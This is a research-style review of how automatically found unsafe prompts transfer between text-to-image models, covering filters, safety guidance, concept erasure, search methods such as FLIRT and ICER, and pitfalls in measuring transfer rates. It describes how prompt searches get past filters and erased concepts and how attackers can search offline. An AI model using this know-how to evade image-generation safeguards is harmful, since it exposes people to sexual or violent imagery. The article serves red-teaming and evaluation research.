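# Transfer of automatically found unsafe prompts across text-to-image models

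## Image generators, automated prompt search and the question of transfer

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Some of these models are open, meaning anyone can download and run them. Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, is the best known open model, and much of the safety research uses it. Other models are available only as commercial services, which run on the provider's computers and behind the provider's filters. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's own tools produce 4 billion images a week.

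All image generators can produce pictures that their makers do not want, such as sexual, violent or hateful ones. Red teaming means deliberately looking for such failures so that developers can fix them before the public runs into them. People used to do this by hand, but since about 2023 researchers have increasingly used prompt search, an automated procedure that proposes prompts, scores the resulting images and uses the scores to propose prompts more likely to produce unwanted images.

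A prompt search runs against one system, the source model, and ends with a list of prompts that made that system produce unsafe images. A transfer test runs the same prompts on a different system, the target model. The transfer rate is the share of these prompts that also produce an unsafe image on the target.

### From prompt to picture

A commercial image service can refuse a request, such as one for a gory scene, before it generates anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes two checks at this stage. A language model compares the request with the company's policy and can refuse it. If the request passes, a separate monitor examines the text and any uploaded pictures, and can still stop the generation. Both checks are prompt filters, which are classifiers outside the generator that block requests before it produces an image. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System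 Card* (2023) records that the company also used lists of blocked words for its 2023 model.

The service may also rewrite the prompt. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes this in the company's hosted version of DALL·E 3, which it retired in March 2026. A language model revised every prompt to add detail and safety guidance, and it could revise the same prompt differently each time. Customers could not turn this off. In OpenAI's own version, the rewriting also removed the names of public figures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a newer form, "thinking mode", in which the system reasons about a basic prompt and can search the web before it generates an image. Rewriting makes transfer harder to measure because the generator no longer receives the exact text on the researcher's list.

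A generator's text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. Many open generators use the text half of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, as their encoder. The encoder contains no filter, but a developer can retrain it so that its output no longer represents a chosen concept.

The encoded prompt then steers the denoiser, the network that makes the picture. It starts from random noise, predicts what part of the current image is noise, subtracts a little of that, and repeats. At every step it makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the system exaggerates the difference between them:

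ε̃ = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, p) − ε(z)]

Here z is the half-finished image, p the encoded prompt, ε the predicted noise, and s a number that sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the image, which a third network, the decoder, then expands into pixels. The starting noise is random, so the same prompt gives a new picture on every run, and some prompts give an unsafe picture only some of the time. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes individual prompts by the percentage of their images that were inappropriate.

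Stable Diffusion and its relatives share this design, but a closed service may not. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into the company's general-purpose model and does not mention an encoder taken from another model.

An image filter is a classifier that examines the finished picture and withholds it if it looks unsafe. It is the last point at which a system can stop a harmful request. Stable Diffusion came with one. OpenAI built DALL·E 3's filter for sexual images on CLIP's image encoder, so the commercial product shared a component with open models. When that filter flagged an image, the service could generate it again, using the classifier to steer the denoiser away from sexual content.

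The share of unsafe prompts that filters stop depends on the subject. OpenAI tested its main Images 2.5 model with prompts written to produce forbidden images. Of these, 77.0% ended in a safe picture, 21.9% were blocked and 1.09% would have shown the user an unsafe picture. For violence, 83.1% ended in a safe picture and 16.3% were blocked, but for sexual content only 10.4% ended in a safe picture and 89.1% were blocked. A sexual prompt that fails to transfer to this service has therefore most likely been stopped by a filter, so its failure provides very little information about the generator.

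*A Safety Report*, a 2026 comparison of image generators, found that Nano Banana Pro tends to silently soften a harmful prompt and produce a milder image, while Seedream 4.5 either blocks the request or lets it through, sometimes with very disturbing results.

### Safety guidance, concept erasure and outside filters

Many transfer experiments compare copies of Stable Diffusion that differ only in their protection, so it matters what each kind of protection changes.

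An outside filter doesn't change what the model generates, only whether anyone sees it. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that the filter is also easy to remove from an open model, because the user has the code.

Safety guidance steers the denoiser while it works. Schramowski and colleagues' method, Safe Latent Diffusion or SLD, adds a third noise prediction at each step, based on a written description of unsafe content, and pushes the image away from it:

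ε̄ = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ], where γ = μ · [ε(z, u) − ε(z)]

The symbol u is the encoded description of unsafe content. The weight μ is zero for every part of the image that is not heading towards such content, so the image from a harmless prompt stays mostly the same. A developer can set how sensitive this test is, how strong the push is, and how many early steps to skip before it begins, or use one of four presets ranging from weak to max. The method needs no retraining and leaves the model's learned weights unchanged, and a user who runs the model at home can remove the extra term.

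Concept erasure does change the weights. Gandikota and colleagues' method, ESD, takes almost the same arithmetic and turns it into a training target:

ε_new(x, c) ← ε_old(x) − η · [ε_old(x, c) − ε_old(x)]

A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise with and without the concept c, and the formula reverses the difference between the two predictions. Training then adjusts a second copy until it produces the resulting prediction without the formula. This takes 1,000 training steps and no new images. By comparison, retraining a whole model on cleaned data took 150,000 GPU hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

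The effect of retraining depends on which weights a developer changes. The prompt enters the denoiser through its cross-attention layers, and retraining only these removes an artist's style when the prompt names the artist. To remove nudity, Gandikota and colleagues retrained the other layers, since nudity can appear in a picture even when the prompt doesn't mention it. *Receler* (2023) keeps the original denoiser and trains small added modules on the output of its cross-attention layers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes other methods that leave the denoiser unchanged and retrain the CLIP text encoder.

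Gandikota and colleagues argue that erasure is safer than a filter or guidance because nobody can simply switch it off. That seems right, but different wording might still bring the concept back. In *AutoPrompt*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a prompt search against SLD at its max setting and against AdvUnlearn, a more recent erasure method, and got unsafe images from both.

A prompt that works on two of these copies has transferred only between closely related models, whichever protections they use. Stable Diffusion with safety guidance has the same weights as plain Stable Diffusion, and a copy with concepts erased has the same training history up to a short final round of changes.

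### How a prompt search works

*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-cited example from a team at Amazon, gave a small language model a handful of prompts written by people and had it write a similar one. Stable Diffusion generated a picture from the new prompt. Two classifiers scored the picture, Q16 for inappropriate content in general and NudeNet for nudity, and it counted as unsafe if either flagged it. In the most successful version of the loop, the new prompt replaced the weakest example if its picture scored higher, so the next prompt was based on a higher-scoring set of examples. The team ran the loop for 1,000 rounds from each of three starting sets.

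The search loop only has to send prompts to the generator and receive pictures, without access to the generator's internals. Researchers call this a black-box search.

The feedback made a large difference. Against Stable Diffusion 1.4, 85.2% of the prompts from this version produced an unsafe image, compared with 33.6% for an older method that chooses its examples once and never updates them. But it also led to repetition. Only 57.1% of the prompts were distinct, and only 30.8% were against SLD at medium strength, even though 90.8% of the prompts succeeded there. Mehrabi and colleagues used prompts from this same version to test transfer between plain and SLD-protected Stable Diffusion, where rates ranged from 50.2% to 99.4%. A high rate on a repetitive list may reflect a fairly small number of ideas that happen to work across models.

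The search also measures harm only by its scores. Because the classifiers make mistakes, the search will favour prompts that exploit those mistakes as readily as prompts that produce real harm.

Later search methods often have requirements beyond producing an unsafe picture. *ART* (2024) looks for prompts that contain nothing objectionable themselves, arguing that most users mean no harm and can still get a shocking picture by accident. Such prompts are also harder for a prompt filter to catch. This requirement could help or hurt transfer. Harmless-looking prompts could pass a filter that might block an explicit one, but they could also depend on some quirk of the source model, whereas an explicit prompt might work on any unfiltered model.

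### Three things that can transfer

Papers use the word "transfer" for at least three different things, and the difference affects what their numbers mean.

In the simplest test of transfer, a search finds an unsafe prompt on one model, and researchers submit the same words to another. FLIRT used this test, and so did *GenBreak* (2025). *GenBreak* trained a language model to write prompts against open generators with filters attached, then tried each finished prompt once on commercial services.

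A trained prompt writer can also be used against more than one image generator. In ART, one fine-tuned language model writes prompts, and a second model that can process images reviews each result and suggests changes. The pair succeeded in 56.25%, 57.87% and 63.31% of cases on three open generators. Because it wrote new prompts for each generator and revised them in response to that generator's pictures, these results show that the writer is versatile, but not whether a prompt that worked on one generator would have worked on the next.

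A search strategy that involves no training can also carry over, which is a still more general form of transfer. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) kept both the proposing model and the judging model frozen, so only the record of earlier attempts changed during a run. They started the procedure afresh against each target, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-schnell and a commercial Stable Diffusion service. Good results on all of these would show that this kind of search can find weaknesses in each one, but the weaknesses could be entirely different.

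GenBreak attributes its results on commercial services partly to the similarity between its training setup and a commercial pipeline, and partly to the stability of its trained prompt writer, which learned to produce high-scoring prompts reliably. The transfer test alone cannot confirm the second explanation, because it tested fixed prompts rather than the writer. The explanation could still be correct if a well-trained writer tends to settle on prompts that work across many models.

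Fixed prompts are the main subject here. Of the three, only fixed prompts keep the input the same while the model changes, so they come closest to a controlled comparison, unless a service rewrites them before they reach the model.

### Why transfer matters

A developer can use a list of prompts that transfers well as a ready-made test set, running the prompts and checking the pictures without searching for new prompts. OpenAI already reuses prompts across its own models. When it gave one fixed set to both Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, the share of unsafe pictures that would have reached users was 1.64% for Images 2.0 and 1.09% for Images 2.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. The company notes that its findings apply to that particular set. Similarly, a new model that passes a borrowed list has shown resistance only to those prompts, and a fresh search might find others within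 hours.

If prompts found on Stable Diffusion regularly work on commercial services, a provider should treat each published weakness in the open model as a possible weakness in its own product. It should also expect attackers to search for prompts on their own computers, where no provider can monitor them, and submit only the finished prompts to the service.

A harder, scientific question is whether two models that fail on the same prompt fail for the same reason. They may share a text encoder or have been trained on the same images from the web, in which case fixing what they share might help every model that uses it. Or the prompt may simply describe something unpleasant, and both models may be good at following prompts. A transfer rate alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

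## How a transfer rate is measured and what could explain it

A transfer rate is a conditional proportion, since it counts only prompts that have already succeeded on the source model:

transfer rate = (prompts that succeed on both models) / (prompts that succeed on the source)

The rate therefore describes a selected list of prompts rather than the target model as a whole, and it depends on the direction of transfer. Suppose researchers run 1,000 prompts on two models, and 50 succeed on model A, 400 on model B and 40 on both. Transfer is 80% from A to B but 10% from B to A. Model B produces unsafe images much more readily, so most prompts that succeed on A also succeed on B, along with many others.

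*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when two success rates from red teaming can be compared. The rates must estimate the same quantity, and the judge (the classifier, vision-language model or person that decides whether an output counts as unsafe) must measure it properly in both cases. The paper's examples come from language models, but both conditions are just as easy to violate with image generators.

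### Prompts, images and attempts

Papers use different denominators to calculate the transfer rate. Suppose a search tries 1,000 prompts on the source model and finds 100 that work. A commercial service blocks 40 of the 100, and 30 of the remaining 60 produce an unsafe image. The transfer rate is 30% of the 100 working prompts. It would be 50% if the researchers counted only the 60 prompts that the service accepted, and 3% if they counted all 1,000 that the search tried. All three figures are reasonable, but rates with different denominators are not directly comparable.

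Counting images instead of prompts also changes the result. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) re-tested several earlier search methods and proposed a new one. For one run of an earlier method, they report that 6.7% of the prompts succeeded but only 2.9% of the images were unsafe.

The two figures differ because a prompt usually counts as successful if any of its images is unsafe. If each image has an independent chance p of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of K images is unsafe is

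1 − (1 − p)^K

If a prompt has a 20% chance of producing an unsafe image each time, it has a 48.8% chance of producing at least one in three images and an 89.3% chance in ten. GenBreak tried each finished prompt once on commercial services, Kharlapenko and colleagues generate three images per prompt with their own method, and *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a rate that counts a prompt as successful if any of ten images is unsafe. Papers using these different settings could therefore report 20%, 49% or 89% for the same prompts on the same model.

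The formula gives the right average only if all prompts are equally risky. If half of the prompts have a 40% chance of producing an unsafe image each time and the other half have no chance, 20% of images are still unsafe, but only 39.2% of prompts succeed at least once in three images. Converting one paper's per-image rate into another's per-prompt rate therefore requires knowing how the unsafe images are spread across the prompts.

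A transfer test can give misleading rates if it allows more attempts on one model than on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a comparison of attack methods on language models. One study had reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an older one, but it gave the new method 392 attempts at each request and the older one a single attempt. With 392 attempts, a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The team also sent unmodified requests to one of the safest models in another comparison, 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. That comparison had reported 88% for its best attack method, with a slightly different judge.

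### Lucky prompts and the retest rate

A prompt search keeps the prompts that succeeded, and because every image starts from random noise, some succeeded by chance. Suppose a search tries 1,000 prompts once each. Of these, 100 are strong prompts that give an unsafe image 80% of the time, and 900 are weak ones that do so 5% of the time. The search will keep about 125 prompts, 80 strong and 45 weak. If the researchers run these again on the same model with fresh noise, only about 66 will succeed, or 53%.

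This 53% is the retest rate, the share of found prompts that succeed again on the source. In this example, a transfer rate of 50% would mean that the target is almost as vulnerable to the prompts as the source. Without the retest rate, a reader could take the same 50% to mean that half the prompts were lost in transfer.

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, measured how starting noise affects models after concept erasure. They ran 200 nudity prompts from a public benchmark, first with one fixed seed (the number that determines the starting noise) per prompt and then with 20 fresh seeds. The averages hardly changed. For ESD, 14.0% of images were unsafe with the fixed seed and 12.75% with the fresh ones. Results for individual prompts varied much more. Among prompts that had looked safe with the fixed seed, 7% of later images were unsafe for ESD, 12% for Receler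 and 25% for EAP, another erasure method.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the retest rate. ESD failed on 28 of the 200 prompts with the fixed seed. The other 172 prompts account for about 240 of the 510 unsafe images from the fresh seeds, which leaves about 270 among the 560 images from the 28 prompts. ESD therefore failed again on those prompts about 48% of the time. The same calculation gives about 39% for Receler and 88% for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. These were ordinary benchmark prompts, and a search that tests each prompt several times might find more reliable ones. But when the source is a protected model, a single success seems to be weak evidence that the prompt will work again even on that model, and the transfer rate is hard to interpret without a retest.

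Some search methods find more stable prompts than others. *SneakyPrompt* (2023) reports that prompts from some earlier methods succeeded significantly less often when reused with different noise. *Prompting4Debugging* (2023) retested each of its own prompts with 10 fresh seeds and found that the choice of seed made little difference. For language models, *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running every discovered attack many times and giving each its own success rate.

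Comparisons across many models often use few random seeds. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) used only two fixed seeds on each of seven open models. By contrast, *No Safe Dose* (2026) based each unsafe rate on 10,000 images and also varied the random seed used in training.

### Near-duplicate prompts

Searches also tend to return variations on a few ideas, as FLIRT did. Kharlapenko and colleagues saw something similar in RPG-RT, a method that trains a model to write prompts. Its successful prompts mostly repeated or recombined fragments of the 33 human-written prompts it started from. Prompts from the same starting point had an average similarity of 0.81, on a scale where identical prompts score 1.

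Repeated ideas among the found prompts can distort the transfer rate. If 60 of 100 prompts are versions of one idea that works on the target, and the other 40 each use a different idea and fail, the transfer rate is 60% even though only one of 41 ideas transferred.

Treating related prompts as independent also makes the result look more certain than it is. For 100 unrelated prompts and a transfer rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. If the prompts instead form 20 groups of five, and the prompts within each group succeed or fail together, the margin is about 22 points.

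A study can account for this by resampling whole groups instead of single prompts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with pairs of reviews of 82 scientific papers. It drew 82 papers at random, with repeats allowed, recalculated the result from all their pairs, and did this 10,000 times to see how much the result varied. In a transfer study, the groups could be clusters of similar prompts.

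### Ordinary prompts as a control

A transfer rate is weak evidence of the search's effect unless it is compared with the rate for a control set of ordinary prompts on the same theme that no search has optimised. If found prompts succeed 50% of the time on the target and ordinary ones 40% of the time, the search explains only ten percentage points. With 100 prompts in each set, even that difference could be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 14 points. With 400 in each set, the margin falls to about 7 points.

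The found prompts have all succeeded on the source model, so they should be compared with ordinary prompts that have also succeeded there. The more explicit ordinary prompts will tend to work on both models. If the selected ordinary prompts also reached 50% on the target, the search would have contributed nothing to transfer.

*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (2024) compares ordinary rewriting with a full search, although it measures direct success rather than transfer. When a language model rewrote prompts with harmless instructions and examples, 9.01% succeeded against ESD and 1.93% against AdvUnlearn. The full search, which learned from its earlier attempts, reached 24.25% and 7.08%. Ordinary rewriting alone therefore achieved more than a third of the full search's success rate against ESD and more than a quarter against AdvUnlearn.

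Kharlapenko and colleagues found a much smaller gain when they rebuilt FGPI, another method that trains a prompt writer. On an open model with a permissive filter, 2.5% of images were unsafe before training and 2.9% after. Training the writer with a more accurate judge raised the figure to 8.3%.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The judge can be wrong in two ways. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe images that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable images that it flags by mistake. If a share p of the images is truly unsafe, the judge will on average flag a share

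r = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the judge flags 24% of the images, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1. The corrected rate is (0.24 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.2, or 20%. A third of the flagged images are false alarms, and the judge misses a fifth of the unsafe images.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. It also shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. In the example above, rates below 33% are overstated and rates above 33% are understated. Differences between models therefore look smaller than they are. If a list of prompts truly succeeded 80% of the time on retest and 10% on the target, the measured rates would be 66% and 17%.

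The correction works only if the TPR is higher than the FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. If the two are close, the formula divides by a number near zero, which magnifies small errors. The correction also adds uncertainty about the judge to the uncertainty about the images. With 200 images from the target, and 100 unsafe and 100 acceptable human-labelled images to test the judge, Lee and colleagues' formula gives the 20% estimate a margin of error of about 11 points. The raw 24% has a smaller margin, about 6 points, but it is biased by the judge's errors.

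In transfer studies, a judge may also be better at assessing one model's output than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each fail half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but its balance of false alarms and missed failures differs, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' results with the same judge error rates can be worse than not correcting them. In a test on biology questions, this shared correction ranked the weaker of two language models first with high confidence. Researchers therefore need human labels for outputs from both the source and target models.

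False alarms also add up over several images. An FPR of 10% per image gives a harmless prompt a 27% chance of counting as a success over three images and a 65% chance over ten. The judge also affects the denominator, because it determines which prompts count as successes on the source model. Correcting the rate on the target model doesn't remove the prompts that never worked on the source.

### How accurate the judges are

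Kharlapenko and colleagues tested common judges against about 1,300 images that members of their team had labelled "no or weak violation", "borderline" or "explicit violation". Only explicit violations counted as unsafe. The judges included the two classifiers from FLIRT (NudeNet and Q16), the open vision-language model InternVL2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received detailed written criteria.

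The table shows the results for nudity on two OpenAI models, DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2. Precision is the share of flagged images that are truly unsafe, and recall is another name for the TPR. The FPRs are calculated from the published precision, recall and image counts, so they are approximate.

| Judge | DALL·E 3: precision | Recall | FPR | GPT-Image-2: precision | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
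| NudeNet | 67% | 8% | 1% | 71% | 24% | 5% |
| Q16 | 27% | 57% | 60% | 80% | 19% | 2% |
| InternVL2 | 35% | 79% | 57% | 33% | 95% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 70% | 13% | 68% | 71% | 16% |

NudeNet missed 92% of the explicit images from DALL·E 3, but only 45% of those from Leonardo.ai, another commercial service. Judged by NudeNet, a list of prompts that worked equally well on both would appear to lose most of its effectiveness when transferred from Leonardo.ai to DALL·E 3.

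Q16 is even less consistent. On DALL·E 3 it flagged acceptable images slightly more often than unsafe ones, so the correction can't be applied there. If 20% of the images from each OpenAI model were truly unsafe, Q16 would flag about 59% of those from DALL·E 3 and 6% of those from GPT-Image-2. A researcher who relied on Q16 would conclude that the prompts hardly transferred.

These numbers come from small sets, 189 images for DALL·E 3 and 64 for GPT-Image-2. The team deliberately included many images that Gemini had scored highly, so the judges' precision on ordinary output could be quite different. The labellers also belong to a team with a competing search method. None of this seems likely to explain a gap as large as 8% versus 70% recall, but the exact values shouldn't be reused to correct other studies.

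Gemini was less accurate on other subjects. On 433 DALL·E 3 images of violence, hate, self-injury and suicide, its precision was 49% and its recall 69%. For most of its results on these subjects, the team multiplied the flagged rate by the precision. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the unsafe images that the judge missed, so in the worked example it would give 16% instead of the true 20%.

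In other studies, the success rate depended heavily on the choice of judge. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) scored one group of machine-written prompts with three judges. The average success rate was 51% with NudeNet, 12% with Q16 and 1.5% with Stable Diffusion's own image filter. When Ma and colleagues tested their search method on FLUX.1-schnell, the rate was 58.7% with the vision-language model Gemma as judge and 1.2% with Google's SafeSearch, which covers fewer kinds of content.

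Human judges also disagree. On Kharlapenko and colleagues' images, agreement between annotators was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and 0.24 to 0.38 for the other subjects. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Ma and colleagues had three trained annotators rate 220 prompt-image pairs for each search method on each model. A pair counted as a success if the prompt looked harmless and the image was harmful. The annotators discussed examples beforehand to agree on a standard. For the team's own method on FLUX.1-schnell, all three annotators rated 2.0% of pairs as successes, at least two rated 11.0% as successes, and at least one rated 37.0% as successes.

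The rule for combining the annotators' votes also affects comparisons. On the same model, ART scored 1.8%, 5.5% and 23.5%. The new method is about as successful as ART if all three annotators must agree, and twice as successful if a majority is enough. A comparison between a source and a target could change too, so researchers should choose the rule for a transfer study before they see the results.

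### Five explanations of transfer

A prompt may be counted as successful on two models because the judge makes the same mistake about both sets of images, even if the models have nothing in common. If so, people looking at the images would find little harm in either set, and a different kind of judge would report far fewer successes on both. When Kharlapenko and colleagues re-scored one run of the rebuilt FGPI, the number of successful prompts fell from 55 out of 75 with the original kind of judge to 5 with Gemini.

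Similar filters could also explain transfer. A search against a filtered source finds prompts that pass its filter, and those prompts will probably pass a similar filter on the target. In that case, changing the filter should change the transfer rate even if the generator stays the same. Kharlapenko and colleagues changed the filter on FLUX.2, an open model. Two trained prompt writers had produced unsafe images 13.0% and 8.3% of the time behind a permissive filter, and both rates fell to zero behind a stricter one. They tested prompt writers rather than a fixed list of prompts, but the generator was the same throughout, so the filter must be responsible for the drop. Still, similar filters can't explain why both generators draw something harmful once a prompt gets through.

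The simplest explanation for transfer is the prompts' ordinary meaning. They describe something unpleasant, perhaps indirectly, and any capable model will draw it. If this is right, prompts should transfer between models with different encoders and different training data, ordinary prompts on the same theme should transfer about as well as automatically found ones, and models that follow instructions better should produce unsafe images more often.

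*Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) took prompts found on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran them on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, where more than half still succeeded. The paper attributes the modest drop in success to differences in how well the models infer implied meaning. That's plausible, but all three models had the same filters, which may account for part of the result.

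Harmless prompts transfer as well. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) optimised prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for an image score unrelated to harm, and those prompts also produced high-scoring images on SDXL-Turbo and Stable Diffusion 3. So some transfer would be expected even if the models shared no particular safety weakness.

A more specific explanation could be a weakness in a shared text encoder. The encoder might encode a harmless-looking prompt almost the same way as an explicit one, and every denoiser using that encoder would then receive the same misleading input. If so, transfer should be high between models with the same encoder, even if their denoisers were trained on different images, and it should fall when researchers replace the encoder.

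*PromptSafe* (2025) found a similar pattern in a defence that learns a set of numbers to steer the encoded prompt away from unsafe content. Numbers learned on Stable Diffusion 1.4 remained effective on version 1.5, which has the same encoder, but worked less well on models with other encoders. This is only weak evidence about attacks, because a defence fitted to one encoder's output would be expected to work less well with another, whether or not unsafe prompts do.

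Finally, the models may have learned the same associations from similar training images. If web pictures of a harmless subject are often sexual or violent, many models will add that content even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Transfer should then depend on how much training data two models share, even if their encoders differ. It should also fall if developers remove the relevant images before training.

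A shared association is hard to distinguish from the prompt's ordinary meaning as the cause of transfer, because either could produce transfer between models with different encoders. Prompts whose meaning doesn't include the harmful content are the most informative. If two models add nudity to a scene that doesn't call for it, following the prompt well can't explain the result, but a shared association could.

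Shared data and shared encoders are also hard to separate as explanations, because models in the same family often have both. CLIP learned from images and captions, so an association in the data can end up in the encoder, and both explanations can be true of the same prompt.

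## Transfer among safety-modified versions of Stable Diffusion

To produce most published transfer figures, researchers run a separate prompt search against each of several safety-modified versions of Stable Diffusion, then test the successful prompts from each search on the other versions. They report the transfer rate from each source to each target in a matrix. These versions are suitable because anyone can download them and they normally return an image whatever the prompt, so refusals and rewritten prompts don't complicate the count.

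### One model at five safety settings

Mehrabi and colleagues used this design to test prompts from FLIRT on plain Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same model with SLD guidance at its four preset strengths. In the table below, each row is a source model and each column is a target model. Each cell shows the rounded percentage of the source's successful prompts that also produced an unsafe image on the target.

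| Source | Plain | Weak | Medium | Strong | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 94 | 85 | 72 | 55 |
| Weak | 91 | 100 | 78 | 66 | 50 |
| Medium | 97 | 95 | 100 | 75 | 56 |
| Strong | 99 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 56 |
| Max | 87 | 84 | 74 | 63 | 100 |

The success rate of prompts from the plain model falls as guidance gets stronger, from 93.8% at the weak setting to 54.7% at the max setting. In the other direction, 99.4% of the prompts from the strong setting also work on the plain model.

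Neither result is surprising, because all five targets share the same weights and differ only in how strongly safety guidance steers pictures away from unsafe content. A prompt that works against strong guidance should usually work against weaker guidance, and on the plain model, which has no safety guidance. Success on the plain model only shows that a prompt produces an unsafe picture without that guidance.

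The figures on the diagonal are 100% by construction, because each list contains only prompts that succeeded on its source model. The team reports no retest, so part of the drop from 100% to 93.8%, for example, could come from prompts that succeeded on the source model by chance.

A text classifier rated 82.7% of the prompts from the plain model as toxic, so their success on the guided copies mainly shows how often guidance fails to block explicit requests. The toxic share was 43.6% for prompts from the weak setting, 11.5% for medium, 1.2% for strong and 18.8% for max. Toxic wording therefore can't explain why prompts from the strong setting transfer so well, although the classifier may miss violent scenes described in neutral words.

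Many prompts were also repeats. On average, only 38.1% of those that FLIRT wrote against the strong setting were distinct.

### Guidance, erasure and negative prompts

*Prompting4Debugging* compared more kinds of protection. Its source models were ESD, SLD at the strong and max settings, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 with a negative prompt, a list of unwanted words that the model steers away from. The search changed each prompt until the protected model's noise predictions resembled those of an unprotected model given an unsafe prompt, so it needed access to the internals of both models. For SLD and the negative-prompt model, the search ran with the protection off, and the finished prompts were tested with it back on.

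The table gives the nudity results, rounded to whole percentages, for one of the paper's two versions of the search. The number of prompts in each list is inferred from the published percentages.

| Source (prompts) | ESD | SLD max | SLD strong | SD 2.0, negative prompt | Plain SD 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (196) | 100 | 95 | 97 | 62 | 81 |
| SLD max (90) | 18 | 100 | 83 | 31 | 56 |
| SLD strong (57) | 19 | 72 | 100 | 18 | 47 |
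| SD 2.0, negative prompt (63) | 41 | 71 | 71 | 100 | 90 |

Prompts found on ESD almost always worked on the two SLD copies, but prompts found on SLD worked on ESD less than a fifth of the time. The other version of the search gave a similar result. Its ESD prompts worked on the two SLD copies 91% and 94% of the time, and its prompts from those copies worked on ESD 33% and 25% of the time.

ESD had blocked more of the original unsafe prompts than any other copy, but the search succeeded against it most often, so whether it counts as a hard source depends on the test. *To Generate or Not?* (2023) found that ESD is sensitive to almost any change in wording. Unmodified nudity prompts succeeded 20.42% of the time, random changes with up to 40 tries per prompt raised this to 57.75%, and the paper's optimised prompts reached 76.05%. Many prompts that work on ESD may therefore be ordinary descriptions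 with slightly altered wording, which would help to explain why they also work on SLD.

The results on the plain model are harder to explain. Every search started from a prompt that had produced an unsafe image without protection, yet only about half of the final prompts from the SLD copies still did so. Luck is an unlikely reason, because prompts from SLD max produced unsafe images with 96% of fresh seeds on SLD max itself. Perhaps some of the prompts depend on the guidance, which alters the image even when it fails to make it safe, but the paper doesn't test this. By contrast, FLIRT's prompts from the same two settings worked on the plain model 99.4% and 86.7% of the time.

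*Prompting4Debugging* also pooled its prompts from all four sources and found that 37.28% of the 405 distinct prompts (about 151) worked on every protected copy. The other three lists could supply at most about 52 of these, so roughly 100 or more must have come from ESD, and the pooled figure mostly reflects that list.

### Adding stronger erasure methods

Two later papers used the same four copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with a different protection: ESD, SLD max, Receler or AdvUnlearn. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced AdvUnlearn because models with erased concepts handled ordinary unsafe prompts well but still failed when the wording was altered slightly. AdvUnlearn trains on such altered prompts and updates the text encoder instead of the denoiser.

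*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* uses a search method called ICER, which started from prompts that had failed on all the protected models. Each rewritten prompt had to produce a picture similar to the original one. In the other paper, AutoPrompt, Liu and colleagues trained a separate prompt writer for each source.

The table below gives both sets of results, again in whole percentages and with inferred list sizes. The last column shows the share of each list that worked on all four copies, a figure only ICER reports. AutoPrompt's matrix seems to be mislabeled with the name of an older method, since its percentages fit the number of prompts that AutoPrompt found.

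| Search and subject | Source (prompts) | ESD | SLD max | Receler | AdvUnlearn | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICER, nudity | ESD (300) | 100 | 54 | 32 | 17 | 8 |
| | SLD max (330) | 46 | 100 | 31 | 22 | 8 |
| | Receler (252) | 40 | 50 | 100 | 13 | 11 |
| | AdvUnlearn (132) | 34 | 45 | 25 | 100 | 14 |
| ICER, violence | ESD (161) | 100 | 41 | 48 | 23 | 6 |
| | SLD max (129) | 59 | 100 | 52 | 22 | 12 |
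| | Receler (129) | 63 | 45 | 100 | 23 | 5 |
| | AdvUnlearn (82) | 40 | 34 | 35 | 100 | 20 |
| AutoPrompt, nudity | ESD (123) | 100 | 59 | 41 | 10 | – |
| | SLD max (141) | 44 | 100 | 40 | 11 | – |
| | Receler (73) | 45 | 73 | 100 | 11 | – |
| | AdvUnlearn (61) | 64 | 77 | 70 | 100 | – |

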